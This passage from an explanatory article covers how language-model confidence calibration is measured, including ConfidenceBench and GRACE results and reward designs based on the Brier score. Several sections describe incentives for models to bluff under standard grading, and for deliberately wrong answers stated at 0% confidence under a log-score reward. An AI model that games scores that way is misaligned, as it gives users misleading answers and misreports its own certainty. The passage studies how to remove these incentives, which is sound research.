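The method assumes a signal detection model with two possible responses and normally distributed evidence. It doesn't fit B's quiz. In a two-choice task, a person who is right half the time has a d′ of zero, so the ratio is undefined.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* found, in simulations and real data, that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance, though much less than the difference between meta-d′ and d′ does. With the usual number of trials, the M-ratio also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that the same people got rather different values when tested again. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared the M-ratio with many alternatives and found none clearly better. Three did about as well, and the others were worse in at least one important respect, most often a strong dependence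 on task performance.

Deliberate errors inflate the M-ratio too. Someone who gives wrong answers on purpose and marks them as guesses lowers their d′ while making their confidence a better guide to which answers are right.

Measures like these can predict how much accuracy a language model gains by skipping the questions it is least sure about. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) calculated a related measure of metacognitive information, then let each model answer only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the gain in accuracy, but the accuracy the models reached depended mainly on their initial accuracy. Answerers A and B show the same pattern. When both skip half the questions, B's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% but remains below A's, which stays at 90%.

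### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score as their main measure. They gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions tested spatial reasoning, calculation or the recall of particular words in books, and others had answers that the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The fourth column of the table is the Brier score each would have got by always stating their overall accuracy, a(1 − a).

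| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The top three have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, while the volunteer's confidence was the most informative relative to their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored as well by stating 69% confidence every time.

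ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. This comparison is unfair to models of middling accuracy. A model that is right half the time and honestly states 50% scores 0.25, which is also worse than the guesser, although it knows far more.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard setting, while its accuracy rose only from 74.9% to 76.6%. Its ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.067, which is within the variation between runs.

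The volunteer is only one person, but a larger comparison had a similar result. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live quiz contests in which the clues to each answer became gradually easier, and recorded when human teams and models answered and how confident they were. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

### Penalising confident wrong answers

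Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that calibration error is the wrong measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right with 0% confidence has an error of 100%. They attribute hallucination partly to ordinary tests, which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

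Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answerer A would answer everything and average 0.6 points. B would average −1 by answering everything and 0.1 by answering only the questions marked 80%, so B gains from using its confidence but still scores below A. Someone who deliberately gives wrong answers can score at most 0, by saying "I don't know" every time. They leave open whether existing models would follow such thresholds.

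*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the proposal into a score for stated confidence by averaging over all thresholds. If the points at each threshold t are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the same stakes as in the umbrella example. Averaging these points evenly over all thresholds and doubling the result gives exactly one point for a right answer minus the Brier score.

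In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues train models with the same reward and prove that it removes the incentive for deliberate errors. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true probability. If the log score replaced the Brier score, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would do better by giving a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence. Giving right answers more weight reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the log score's penalty grows too steeply as p rises from zero.

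They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The table shows how it performed on similar questions.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same answers, confidence from word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
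| Same answers, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Reward for right answers minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Rewarding only right answers lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but the AUROC was 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model with 63% accuracy gets an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 if it always states 100% confidence. The middle three rows use the same answers, so their Brier scores differ only because of the confidence estimates, much as Gneiting and Raftery compared spreads around fixed pressure forecasts. The probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer were the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they were far too high.

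The combined reward made calibration much better but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, close to the model's 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

Damani and colleagues found that, on six datasets unlike the training questions, the combined reward gave better calibration than the reward for right answers alone (an ECE of 0.21 instead of 0.46) and slightly better accuracy (56.2% instead of 53.9%). The calibration was still much worse than on familiar questions, where the ECE was 0.03.
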